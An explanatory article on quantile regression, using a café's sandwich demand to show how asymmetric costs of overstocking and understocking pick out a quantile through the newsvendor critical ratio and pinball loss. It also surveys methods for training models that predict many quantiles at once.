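# Predicting Conditional Quantiles Instead of a Mean: Asymmetric Costs, Outliers and Trust

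## What does a predicted average leave out?

Quantile regression is a family of statistical and machine-learning methods that predict quantiles of an outcome, such as its median or 90th percentile, from a set of inputs. Ordinary regression predicts the outcome's average. A bakery could use either to forecast tomorrow's demand from the weekday and the weather. Demand can still differ between two Tuesdays with the same weather, so the inputs determine, at best, a *conditional distribution*, which gives the probabilities of all possible outcomes for those inputs. A *point forecast* replaces that distribution with a single number.

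Point forecasts dominate in practice, although few statisticians defend them on principle. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) takes the view that forecasts should be probability distributions, and gives reasons why single numbers persist that include reporting requirements and tradition. The demand-forecasting textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* says that a point forecast on its own conveys "an illusion of certainty".

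### Reading quantiles off a sales record

Suppose a café has noted how many of one sandwich its customers asked for on twenty comparable days.

| Demand | Days | Share of days | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Customers asked for 500 sandwiches in all, so the mean is 500 / 20 = 25. The last column adds up the shares from the top. It is the *cumulative distribution function*, written F(y), which gives the probability that demand is y or less. (Here the share of past days stands in for the probability, which is a large assumption with only twenty days.)

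The *quantile* at level τ is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. To find it, go down the last column to the first row where the cumulative share reaches τ, and read off the demand. For τ = 0.2, the first row falls short at 0.10 and the second gets there with 0.30, so the 0.2 quantile is 15. The *median* is the 0.5 quantile, and the same procedure gives 20. The 0.8 quantile is 30, and the 0.95 quantile is 40. In symbols, with x for the inputs:

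Q(τ | x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ τ

The word "smallest" settles ties. Any number from 25 up to just under 30 has exactly three quarters of the days at or below it, so each could be the 0.75 quantile. By convention, statisticians take the lowest, 25, as Koenker (2017) notes in *Quantile regression 40 years on*. The "≥" is needed because real counts take only separate values. No demand level has exactly 20% of the days at or below it, so the 0.2 quantile is 15, which has 30%. For an outcome that varies smoothly, such as temperature, the match is exact.

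The *quantile function* gives Q for every level between 0 and 1. It holds the same information as the table, read from right to left. Any two of its values make a *prediction interval*. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, 10 and 40, bound a 90% interval for the sandwich, though 19 of the 20 days (95%) fall inside it because of the lumps.

### Why ordinary training produces an average

A regression model learns by minimizing a measure of its prediction error, the *loss*, on past data. The choice of loss determines which feature of the distribution the model predicts, often without anyone choosing that feature deliberately.

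The usual choice is the squared error. If the café predicts the same number a every day, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The variance does not depend on the prediction a, so the mean gives the lowest average squared error. For the sandwich, the variance is 225. Predicting the mean, 25, gives an average squared error of 225, and predicting 20 gives 250.

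Absolute error, |Y − a|, by contrast, is lowest on average when the prediction is the median. Raising the prediction by one sandwich adds one to the error on every day when demand was at or below the old prediction, and subtracts one on every day when demand was above it. The total therefore stops falling when about half the days lie on each side. For the sandwich, predicting 20 gives an average absolute error of 9, and predicting 25 gives 9.5.

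Given enough data and flexibility, a model trained with squared error predicts the conditional mean, which is the mean outcome for each combination of inputs, and a model trained with absolute error predicts the conditional median. A less flexible model, such as a straight line, gets only as close as its shape allows. Predicting other quantiles requires the pinball loss, an asymmetric version of the absolute error.

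People who ask for a "best prediction" without naming a loss can end up rewarding the wrong forecaster. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the true distribution and always forecast its mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the distribution was so skewed that its median was only 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster who issued the median scored 0.86. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) found the same problem in forecasts of when an event will happen. Scoring mean forecasts by absolute error disturbed the ranking of the forecasters, and scoring their medians restored it.

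### Same mean, different risks

Suppose the café also sells a wrap. Over the same twenty days, customers asked for 23 wraps on five days, 25 on ten days and 27 on five days. The mean is again 25, so a model trained with squared error would forecast the same demand for both products.

If the café makes 25 of each every morning and throws away the leftovers, it discards 10 wraps over the twenty days and turns away 10 customers who wanted a wrap. It discards 95 sandwiches and turns away 95 customers who wanted a sandwich. The quantiles show this difference, with a 90% interval of 23 to 27 for the wrap and 10 to 40 for the sandwich.

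The spread that a single model predicts can also change with the inputs. The university lecture notes *Quantile Regression* (2026) fit quantiles of body mass index (weight divided by height squared) to data on boys aged 2 to 20. The predicted 90% interval runs from 13.8 to 18.3 for a boy of about four and a half, and from 16.8 to 27.4, more than twice as wide, for a boy of fifteen and a half. A curve of mean body mass index against age would not show this widening.

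The same notes show why a doctor would care. A ten-year-old boy has a body mass index of 22, and the average at that age is around 17. Many healthy children are also above average, so the mean alone can't determine whether he is overweight. US health authorities define overweight as between the 85th and 95th percentiles, which are 20.4 and 25.0 in the notes' sample of ten-year-olds. By that definition, he is overweight.

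The data on those ten-year-olds are also *skewed*, meaning that one tail of the distribution is longer than the other. The median is 16.9, the 0.05 quantile is 2.4 below it, and the 0.95 quantile is 8.1 above it. Sandwich demand is skewed in the same direction, and its mean of 25 is a poor description of a typical day, since demand exceeded 25 on only five days out of twenty. Reporting a standard deviation alongside the forecast doesn't fully fix this, because it doesn't show which tail is longer. The standard deviation of sandwich demand is 15, and a reader who pictures a symmetrical bell curve of that width around 25 will expect demand below zero on about one day in twenty.

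A distribution with several peaks is even harder to summarize. Suppose a kiosk outside a lecture hall sells 40 sandwiches on days with a lecture and 10 on days without, and half the days have lectures. The mean is 25, a number the kiosk never sells. Its 90% interval is 10 to 40, the same as the café's, so a single interval doesn't show the gap either. Quantiles near the middle are needed to show it, since the 0.4 quantile is 10 and the 0.6 quantile is 40. This is a reason to predict many quantiles rather than only an upper and a lower one.

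### Uncertainty about an average and uncertainty about tomorrow

Many reports that give a range around a forecast use a *confidence interval* for the mean rather than a prediction interval. Statisticians construct confidence intervals so that, over many repeated samples, a stated share of them would contain the true mean. For the sandwich, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 31.

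A café owner who took the confidence interval as the likely range for tomorrow would have been wrong on nine of the twenty days. More data makes the mistake worse. With 2,000 days of the same pattern, the confidence interval would shrink to about 24.4 to 25.6 because the average would be known very precisely, but the prediction interval would still run from 10 to 40 because demand would vary as much from day to day as before.

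*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* reports three preregistered, randomised experiments by Zhang, Heck and colleagues on how readers understand scientific findings. They concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes, and that the usual emphasis on precision over variability can produce sizable misperceptions.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

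Uncertainty can also be divided by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which for a model usually means a lack of relevant data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of someone who knows no Swahili, who may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing comparable would tell them how the coin will land.

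The conditional distribution describes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which would remain even if the distribution were known perfectly. The epistemic part is the doubt about whether the estimated distribution is right, and it is considerable for the café. If one of the two 40-sandwich days had been an 80-sandwich day, the 0.95 quantile would have doubled from 40 to 80. The definition of a quantile does not require the predicted range to widen when data are scarce, so a model can return a narrow interval for a product with hardly any records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure of her own estimate of 20%. A quantile forecast is like the 50% or the 20% in that it doesn't include how sure the forecaster should be of it.

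The boundary between the two kinds depends on the model. The jump between 10 and 40 looks like pure chance if the kiosk's forecaster has no lecture timetable, but becomes predictable once the timetable is an input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

Researchers disagree about whether the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty are worth keeping. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities people use them for, while Sale and colleagues reply that the distinction is sound as long as one states the modelling setup. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), which reviews the dispute, proposes asking which of more data, more computation or a more flexible model would reduce the uncertainty. In its experiments, where the true probabilities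 were known, very small neural networks were more uncertain than they should have been. Larger networks removed this excess uncertainty but extra data did not, so someone who only added data would have mistaken it for randomness in the outcome. Another model was overconfident when it had little data and correctly became less certain as the data grew, which is evidence against the common shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is whatever shrinks with more data. The distinction is still useful for quantiles, provided one states which inputs and which model are held fixed.

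### Where the idea came from

One way to fit a line through the middle of the data is to minimise absolute error. Koenker, one of the founders of quantile regression, traces this method to Boscovich in the eighteenth century, then to Laplace, and to Edgeworth, who in 1888 proposed a full median regression with a workable algorithm. The method languished until the 1950s, when researchers recognised that the calculation was a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. As far as Koenker is aware, nobody had thought it interesting to fit any quantile other than the median.

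Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett began working on regression quantiles in the mid-1970s. They noticed that if absolute errors are weighted by τ for observations above the fitted line and by 1 − τ for those below it, the line moves until roughly a share τ of the observations lies below it, as it should for the τ quantile. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, named the estimates and derived their large-sample behaviour. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, later presented the method to economists as a step from one model of the mean to a set of models, one per quantile, with examples from chief executives' pay, household spending on food and infant birthweight.

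The modern case for giving quantiles to the people who use a forecast rests on two claims. The first is that quantiles let people choose a higher or lower number depending on which mistake costs them more. From the same forecast, a café owner who hates turning customers away might make 30 or 40 sandwiches, while one who hates waste might make 15. The second claim is that people trust a model more when they can see the range. Whether the café owner trusts the forecast is a separate question from whether its quantiles are reliable, for example whether about 80% of outcomes really do fall below the predicted 0.8 quantile.

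## How do the costs of being too high or too low pick out a quantile?

Each morning the café decides how many sandwiches to make. It can't make more at noon, and it throws away whatever is left at closing. Economists call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (Pury, 2025) dates it to Edgeworth in 1888. Edgeworth's version was about a bank deciding how much cash to hold for withdrawals. He also proposed median regression that year.

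Two numbers describe what a mistake costs. The *underage cost*, cu, is the cost per unit of having too little, and the *overage cost*, co, is the cost per unit of having too much. If the café makes a sandwiches and customers ask for D, the day's cost is

cu × (D − a) if D is above a, and co × (a − D) otherwise.

Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, start from the same cost function. The best order has the lowest expected cost, averaged over the whole distribution of demand.

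### The cost of one more sandwich

Suppose the café plans to make a sandwiches and wonders about one more. If demand turns out to be a or less, the extra sandwich goes in the bin and costs co. This happens with probability F(a). If demand is higher, the café sells the extra sandwich and avoids a cost of cu, which happens with probability 1 − F(a). The expected change in cost is therefore

co × F(a) − cu × (1 − F(a)) = (cu + co) × F(a) − cu

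This is negative, so the extra sandwich is worth making, as long as F(a) is below cu / (cu + co). Since F(a) can only rise as a grows, the change in cost never turns negative again once it has reached zero. The café should keep adding sandwiches until it reaches the smallest a for which

F(a) ≥ cu / (cu + co)

That is the definition of a quantile at level τ = cu / (cu + co), a fraction called the *critical ratio* or critical fractile. For a quantity that varies smoothly, the slope of the expected cost replaces the cost of one more unit. The slope is (cu + co) × F(a) − cu, which is zero where F(a) equals the critical ratio.

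The best order depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A café that loses $40 on each missed sale and $10 on each leftover should make as many sandwiches as one that loses $4 and $1. If F(a) equals the critical ratio, making one more sandwich doesn't change the average cost, so more than one order size is optimal.

### Leaning high and leaning low from one distribution

Say the sandwich sells for $5 and its ingredients cost $1. A missed sale costs the $4 margin and a leftover costs $1, so the critical ratio is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The 0.8 quantile of sandwich demand is 30.

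Now suppose the filling is smoked salmon, the price is still $5, and the ingredients cost $4. A missed sale costs $1 and a leftover costs $4, so the critical ratio falls to 0.2, and the 0.2 quantile is 15. The table shows the results of each possible order over the twenty days on record.

| Order | Leftovers in 20 days | Customers turned away | Cost per day, cu = 4, co = 1 | Cost per day, cu = 1, co = 4 |
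|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 60.00 | 15.00 |
| 15 | 10 | 210 | 42.50 | **12.50** |
| 20 | 40 | 140 | 30.00 | 15.00 |
| 25 (the mean) | 95 | 95 | 23.75 | 23.75 |
| 30 | 170 | 70 | **22.50** | 37.50 |
| 40 | 340 | 40 | 25.00 | 70.00 |
| 80 | 1,100 | 0 | 55.00 | 220.00 |

Demand has the same distribution in both cases, but the best order is above the mean for the cheap filling and below it for the salmon. Ordering the quantile instead of the mean cuts the cost by 5% for the cheap filling and by 47% for the salmon. Daily profit, which is the margin on all demand minus this cost, rises from $76.25 to $77.50 for the cheap sandwich and from $1.25 to $12.50 for the salmon.

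The two savings differ because the mean lies farther from the right quantile in one case than in the other. Summing the one-more-sandwich formula over every sandwich between two orders gives the extra cost of choosing the wrong one, which is (cu + co) times the area between the cumulative curve F and the critical ratio. Between 25 and 30 sandwiches, F is 0.75, only 0.05 below the ratio of 0.8, so the extra cost is 5 × 0.05 × 5 = $1.25. Between 15 and 25 sandwiches, F is 0.30 for the first five and 0.55 for the next five, well above the ratio of 0.2, so the extra cost is 5 × (0.10 × 5 + 0.35 × 5) = $11.25.

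The mean did well for the cheap filling partly by luck. The rare day of 80 sandwiches pulls the mean up to 25, which is the 0.75 quantile, so ordering the mean is optimal for a product whose missed sales cost three times as much as its leftovers. With another demand pattern the mean would match another cost ratio, so anyone who orders the mean is accepting a cost ratio without having checked it.

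Even with the best order, the café loses $22.50 a day on the cheap sandwich, which is most of the original cost, because choosing the right quantile doesn't make demand any less uncertain. An input that explained the day of 80 sandwiches, much as the timetable explained the kiosk's busy days, could save much more than $1.25.

### Pinball loss

The *pinball loss* is the training loss behind quantile regression. For a prediction a and an outcome y, at level τ, it is

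τ × (y − a) if y is above a, and (1 − τ) × (a − y) otherwise.

The pinball loss, plotted against the error, is a V whose arms have unequal slopes, given by Koenker and Bassett's weights of τ and 1 − τ. Statisticians also call it the tick, hinge or "linlin" loss.

To see how it relates to the café's costs, set τ to the critical ratio, cu / (cu + co). Then 1 − τ equals co / (cu + co). Multiplying the pinball loss by cu + co cancels the denominators and leaves cu × (y − a) for a shortage and co × (a − y) for a surplus. So

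newsvendor cost = (cu + co) × pinball loss at the critical ratio

Suppose the café makes 30 of the cheap sandwiches and customers ask for 40. The cost is $4 × 10 = $40, and the pinball loss at level 0.8 is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The cost is 5 times the pinball loss every day, so a model that minimises average pinball loss at level 0.8 also minimises the café's average cost.

This holds for one product at a time. If a model forecasts a thousand products and is trained on the unweighted sum of their pinball losses, a unit of loss on a $2 roll counts as much as a unit of loss on a $60 cake. Multiplying each product's loss by its own cu + co makes the sum equal the shop's total cost. When leftovers are worthless, that weight is the product's price, because the price is the margin plus the ingredient cost.

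Choosing any other error measure also means choosing costs, usually by accident. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5, so a company that scores its forecasters on absolute error treats a missed sale and a leftover as equally bad. Like Gneiting, Kolassa (2020) argued in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* that the best forecast depends on the measure. Percentage error, which divides each error by the actual outcome, is an awkward case. In a 2007 survey of businesses that Gneiting tabulates, 44% of respondents used percentage error and only 9% used squared error.

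The commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates how far minimizing the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can lower a forecast. For a slow-selling product with skewed demand and a mean of 2, the median, which minimizes the mean absolute error (MAE), is 1.68, while the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is 0.69. Overforecasting on a day with few sales produces a very large percentage error, so a forecaster can score better by forecasting low. A shop that stocked to the 0.69 forecast would be out of stock most of the time, despite scoring well on percentage error.

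### Finding the two costs in a shop

A product that spoils overnight has a price p, a unit cost c and a salvage value s, which is what a leftover still brings in. The underage cost is p − c and the overage cost is c − s, so the critical ratio is (p − c) / (p − s). These include only costs that change with one more unit, which excludes the café's rent and the wages of staff who would be there anyway. A fee for collecting waste is included and raises the overage cost.

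*Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a baker who makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50 and donates the leftovers. A missed sale costs $1.40 and a leftover costs 10 cents, so the critical ratio is about 93%. Demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, and if it follows a bell curve, the baker should make about 618 bagels.

Markdowns can raise the best order substantially. If the café sells leftover salmon sandwiches for $2.50 in the last half hour, the overage cost drops from $4 to $1.50. The critical ratio doubles to 0.4 and the best order rises from 15 to 20. This assumes that the discount doesn't attract people who would have paid full price at lunch. If it does, the lost margin is another cost of having leftovers.

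The model assumes a single selling period. *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024) considers this appropriate for groceries with a very short shelf life, such as fruit, vegetables and meat. The assumption fits tinned soup less well, because a tin left tonight can be sold tomorrow. The overage cost is little more than a day's storage, and tomorrow's order has to allow for the tins already on the shelf. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (Winkelmann, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one-period formula with simulations over several days, in which demand, spoilage and short deliveries are uncertain.

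The underage cost is harder to measure than the overage cost. A shop can easily count its stale sandwiches, but a customer who finds the shelf empty may buy something else, come back tomorrow, or never come back, and the till records none of this. Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, measured these losses at a mail-order company that sold bedding and home accessories. They identified 22,921 customers who ordered during a five-week period and tracked their purchases for another 13 months.

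About 22% of the items that customers ordered were out of stock. Customers could wait for a delivery, but the company completed sales on only 62% of these items, compared with 86% of those in stock. A missing item also lowered the share of other items in the same order that became completed sales, from 83.1% to 71.2%, since someone who can't get the sheets has less use for the matching pillowcases. Over the following 13 months, customers who had found everything out of stock bought about 22% less than customers who had found everything available.

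The last figure is the least certain, because stockouts did not fall on customers at random. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for how recently, how often and how much each customer had bought before, but people who order the items that run out may differ in other ways. They also warn that the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other retailers. Still, the direction of the effects is enough to show that the margin alone understates cu in the newsvendor formula. The company had never measured the cost of a stockout, and its stock levels were consistent with giving that cost no weight.

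The cost of a stockout also depends on how the shop handles it. Telephone staff used one of five scripts when an item was missing. Telling customers that the item was "extremely popular" earned an average profit of $20.51 per missing item, against $18.18 for simply saying it was out of stock. Offering a 10% discount to wait earned $15.97, and the customers offered it were also among those whose later purchases fell most.

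The best bagel order doesn't depend much on the exact underage cost. If lost goodwill doubled the cost of a missed sale to $2.80, the critical ratio would rise from about 93% to about 97%, and the baker would make only about 25 more bagels. The salmon sandwich order is far more sensitive. If each customer whom the café turns away also costs it $3 in future business, cu rises from 1 to 4, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best order rises from 15 to 20. At $15 of future business, the ratio is 0.8 and the best order is 30. An unmeasured estimate of lost future business can therefore move a thin-margin product from cautious to generous stocking.

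The formula also works backwards, so we can check a target by asking what cost ratio it implies. A *service level* is the probability of meeting all demand in a period, and for a newsvendor it should equal the critical ratio. Winkelmann and colleagues report that online grocers aim for 97% to 99%, because a shopper who can't get one item may abandon the whole basket. A target of 97% makes sense if a missing item costs about 32 times as much as a spare one, and 99% makes sense if it costs 99 times as much. Those ratios are conceivable when a whole basket is at stake. *Choice under uncertainty* reports that some managers set targets such as 99.99%, which implies a ratio of 9,999 to 1 and would be hard to defend for almost any supermarket product.

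### Lopsided costs outside retail

A wind farm that sells its power in advance has to forecast the wind, and Gneiting's *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* describes what happens when the forecast is wrong. If the wind is stronger than forecast, the farm can sell the surplus only at a loss. If it is weaker, the farm has to buy the missing power on the spot market. If the farm lost three times as much on each unit of missing power as on each unit of surplus, it should promise the 0.25 quantile of its output rather than the mean.

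The example has a complication, because the forecast is of wind speed and the money depends on power, which grows with the cube of the speed until the turbines reach their limit. The costs are therefore not proportional to the error in the forecast. The quantile rule survives this. A conversion that never decreases keeps outcomes in the same order, so the wind speed that the outcome stays below a quarter of the time converts to the power that the farm stays below a quarter of the time. (The mean has no such property, since the cube of the average speed is not the average of the cubes.)

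*Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) gives the general result. The α quantile is an optimal forecast when underprediction costs α × (g(y) − g(x)) and overprediction costs (1 − α) × (g(x) − g(y)), where x is the forecast, y the outcome, and g any function that never decreases. Conversely, under mild conditions, if the α quantile is optimal for every possible distribution, the costs must have this form. A cost that jumps, such as a contract penalty for any shortage above 50 units, generally doesn't fit. The decision-maker can still work out the expected cost of each option from the full distribution, as in the sandwich table, but no single quantile level will be right for every day.

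Airlines face the same problem when they sell seats at two fares. Suppose leisure travellers book early for $100 and business travellers book late for $400. Each business traveller the airline turns away costs it $300, because it sold the seat for $100 instead of $400. Each seat it holds back and fails to sell costs it $100. The critical ratio is 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75, so the airline should hold back a number of seats equal to the 0.75 quantile of late demand. Ken Littlewood worked out this rule at the British Overseas Airways Corporation.

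Staffing has the same structure, since too many workers leave some idle and too few create queues. So does promising when work will be finished. *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a project schedule, where too large a buffer wastes resources and too small a buffer can bring contractual fines. A builder who pays $900 for each day of delay and loses $100 for each day a crew stands idle should quote the 0.9 quantile of the project's duration.

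Sometimes the costs can only be inferred from people's forecasts. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, compared past forecasts with outcomes and asked which costs would make the forecasts sensible. They concluded that the US Federal Reserve treated overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as costly as underpredicting it. If the costs are proportional to the error, that corresponds to forecasting the 0.4 quantile. A plausible reason they give is that a false sign of recovery could lead the bank to keep interest rates too high in a slump. A computer manufacturer in the same study weighted underforecasts about four times as heavily as overforecasts, which again corresponds to the 0.8 quantile.

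Inferences like these depend on the forecasters being rational, because a forecaster who is simply too pessimistic produces the same forecasts as one who fears overprediction. The bias may also vary, since Schmidt, Katzfuß and Gneiting found signs in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* that economic growth forecasts are overstated in anticipation of extreme events.

### When the mean is the right number

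The mean minimises squared error, so it is the best forecast when costs grow with the square of the error, in either direction. Missing by ten units is then a hundred times as bad as missing by one. Few shops have costs like this, though a planner who pays steeply rising rates for last-minute corrections in both directions might come close. The mean also minimises some more unusual losses, known as Bregman losses, but squared error is the only one of these that depends on the size of the error alone.

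A much more common reason to want the mean is that means add up. Suppose the café opens a second branch with the same pattern of sandwich demand, independent of the first. Mean total demand is 25 + 25 = 50, and it would still be 50 if demand at the two branches were linked. Quantiles don't add up this way. The two medians add up to 40, but the median of total demand is 45. The two 0.2 quantiles add up to 30, but the 0.2 quantile of total demand is 35.

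At high levels, adding up the quantiles usually errs the other way and gives too high a figure. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* notes that the 0.95 quantile of demand across several sites is almost always smaller than the sum of the sites' own 0.95 quantiles, because the sites rarely have their busiest days together. For two independent products like the slow seller above, with a mean of 2 each, the separate 0.95 quantiles add up to about 9.5, while the 0.95 quantile of the total is about 7.8. The two café branches are an exception. Their 0.95 quantiles are 40 each, which sum to 80, but the 0.95 quantile of their total is 100, because each branch has a 5% chance of an 80-sandwich day, just outside its own quantile, and the chance that at least one has such a day is nearly 10%.

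Budgets are totals, so they should be based on means. If the café's accountant planned the next twenty days by adding up daily 0.8 quantiles, the plan would allow for 600 sandwiches, compared with the 500 that customers asked for in the past record. The mean is also enough for anything proportional to demand, such as the flour used by a bakery that bakes only to order, because average flour use depends on average demand and not on the spread around it.

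A chain of cafés therefore needs more than one forecast for the same sandwich. Head office can add up the branches' means to plan its spending, but each branch needs the quantile at its own critical ratio to decide how many to make in the morning.

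## How can one model learn every quantile?

The critical ratio determines which quantile the café should stock, but someone still has to predict that quantile. The owner could read it off a table if the café had records of twenty comparable days, but a forecasting model rarely has comparable days. Its data may include only one rainy Tuesday with a street market outside, when customers asked for 22 sandwiches. The model has to estimate how much demand would vary on each kind of day from many single outcomes like this one.

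### How pinball loss finds a quantile

The slope of the pinball loss makes this possible. Dividing the one-more-sandwich formula by cu + co gives the average slope at a prediction ŷ:

F(ŷ) − τ

For the sandwich at level 0.8, a prediction of 27 has 15 of the 20 days below it, so the slope is 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05 and training raises the prediction. A prediction of 33 has 17 days below it, so the slope is 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.05 and training lowers it. The prediction settles at 30, the 0.8 quantile.

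Training the model doesn't require knowing F. Each past day pushes the prediction up with force τ if demand was above it, or down with force 1 − τ if demand was below it, and over many days the pushes average out to the slope. Because the model uses the same parameters for many days, the rainy Tuesday also moves the predictions for other rainy days and other Tuesdays. A flexible model with plenty of data can balance the pushes separately for each kind of day, which gives the conditional quantile. A straight line can balance them only across all days, so a line fitted for τ = 0.8 may be above demand on 80% of days and still be too low every Saturday.

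Pinball loss pushes a prediction equally hard whether it missed by a little or a lot, whereas under squared error a miss ten times as large pushes ten times as hard. The training signal from pinball loss therefore shows which way to move the prediction but not how far. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of forecasting models from the software-monitoring company Datadog. The paper argues that this missing information makes it hard for AdamW, the standard training algorithm for large models, to set the size of each step. The team chose a different algorithm, NorMuon, for most of the network.

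### Adding past errors to a mean forecast

The simplest way to get quantiles is to add the quantiles of a model's past errors to its forecast, which doesn't require pinball loss. Suppose the café already has a model that forecasts mean demand. The owner measures its errors on ten days kept out of its training data, because models fit their training data more closely than other data. In increasing order, the errors (demand minus forecast) are −9, −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10. Their 0.8 quantile is 4 and their 0.2 quantile is −6. If tomorrow's forecast is 25, the 0.8 quantile of demand is 29 and the 0.2 quantile is 19.

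Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe two common versions in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. *Split conformal prediction* takes a quantile of the absolute errors and adds it to and subtracts it from the forecast. This guarantees a chosen coverage as long as new days resemble the held-out ones. *Residual bootstrapping* repeatedly adds randomly chosen past errors to the forecast to build a set of possible outcomes.

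Both work with any point forecast, including one from a model the user can't retrain, but they apply the same errors to every day. A forecast of 8 for a quiet Monday becomes a range of 2 to 12, and a forecast of 60 for a market day becomes 54 to 64, although demand probably varies much more on the market day. In the body mass index data, errors pooled over all ages would give a four-year-old and a fifteen-year-old ranges of equal width, although the older boy's should be more than twice as wide. Storing the errors as percentages helps only if the spread grows in proportion to the forecast. Absolute errors also produce a symmetrical range, which doesn't show a long upper tail like the sandwich's.

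### A separate model for each level

Fitting a separate model for each level with pinball loss removes the assumption that every day has the same spread. Koenker and Bassett did this with straight lines, and others have since used decision trees and neural networks. An input such as the street market can strongly affect the 0.9 model's prediction while barely changing the 0.5 model's.

Langford, Oliveira and Zadrozny (2006), in *Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification*, showed how to predict quantiles with yes-or-no classifiers. Their method trains about a hundred classifiers, each of which predicts whether the outcome will reach a different threshold t. In training, outcomes that reach t have weight τ and outcomes that fall short have weight 1 − τ. The best prediction is then "yes" exactly when the probability of falling short is less than τ, which means that t is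 below the τ quantile. If demand can range from 0 to 100 and the classifiers for the 30 lowest of 100 evenly spaced thresholds predict "yes", the estimated quantile is about 30.

They tested this against linear quantile regression and a more flexible method, kernel regression, at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, on incomes, charity donations and house prices. On incomes and Californian house prices, classifiers built from decision trees had clearly the lowest pinball loss and linear quantile regression did worst. Yet the share of outcomes below the linear predictions was consistently close to τ. This is the Saturday problem again, since a line can have the right share of outcomes below it overall and still be wrong for particular inputs. For donations, one input was strongly and linearly related to the outcome, and linear quantile regression did best at levels 0.5 and 0.9.

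Training a separate model for each quantile level takes more computing and storage as the number of levels grows. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026), a paper on predicting how long patients survive, notes how much computing an earlier method needs to fit one neural network per level. A café that wanted all nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 would have to train and store nine models. If the price of salmon rose and the critical ratio moved to 0.15, the café would need a tenth model.

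### One network with an output for each level

Most of what a network learns about demand, such as its weekly pattern, is useful for predicting every quantile. A single network can therefore share its internal layers across quantiles and have one output for each. Its training loss is the sum or average of the pinball losses for those outputs.

The network in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) forecasts economic series such as employment. It has about one million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each series and each future month, it returns nine quantiles, at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The loss adds up the pinball losses over all series, months and levels.

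The levels need not be evenly spaced or equally weighted. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) train a forecasting model on five levels, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They weight each level by the length of the part of the 0-to-1 scale closest to it. The part closest to the median runs from 0.375 to 0.625, so the median has weight 0.25. The part closest to 0.9 runs from 0.825 to 1, so that level has weight 0.175. The weighted sum of the losses approximates the average pinball loss over all levels. Twice that average is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a standard measure of how well a whole predicted distribution fits the outcome.

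### The level as an input

A fixed list of outputs still answers only the questions on the list. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, removed the list by making τ an input to the network, alongside the weekday and the weather. They called the method *simultaneous quantile regression*. In training, each example gets a freshly drawn random level every time the network sees it:

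```
repeat until the loss stops falling:
    take a batch of past examples (x, y)
    for each example:
        τ = a random number between 0 and 1
        q = network(x, τ)
        if y > q:  loss = τ × (y − q)
        else:      loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)
    adjust the network to lower the average loss of the batch

afterwards, for a new input x:
    median       = network(x, 0.5)
    90% interval = network(x, 0.05) to network(x, 0.95)
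    best order   = network(x, cu / (cu + co))
```

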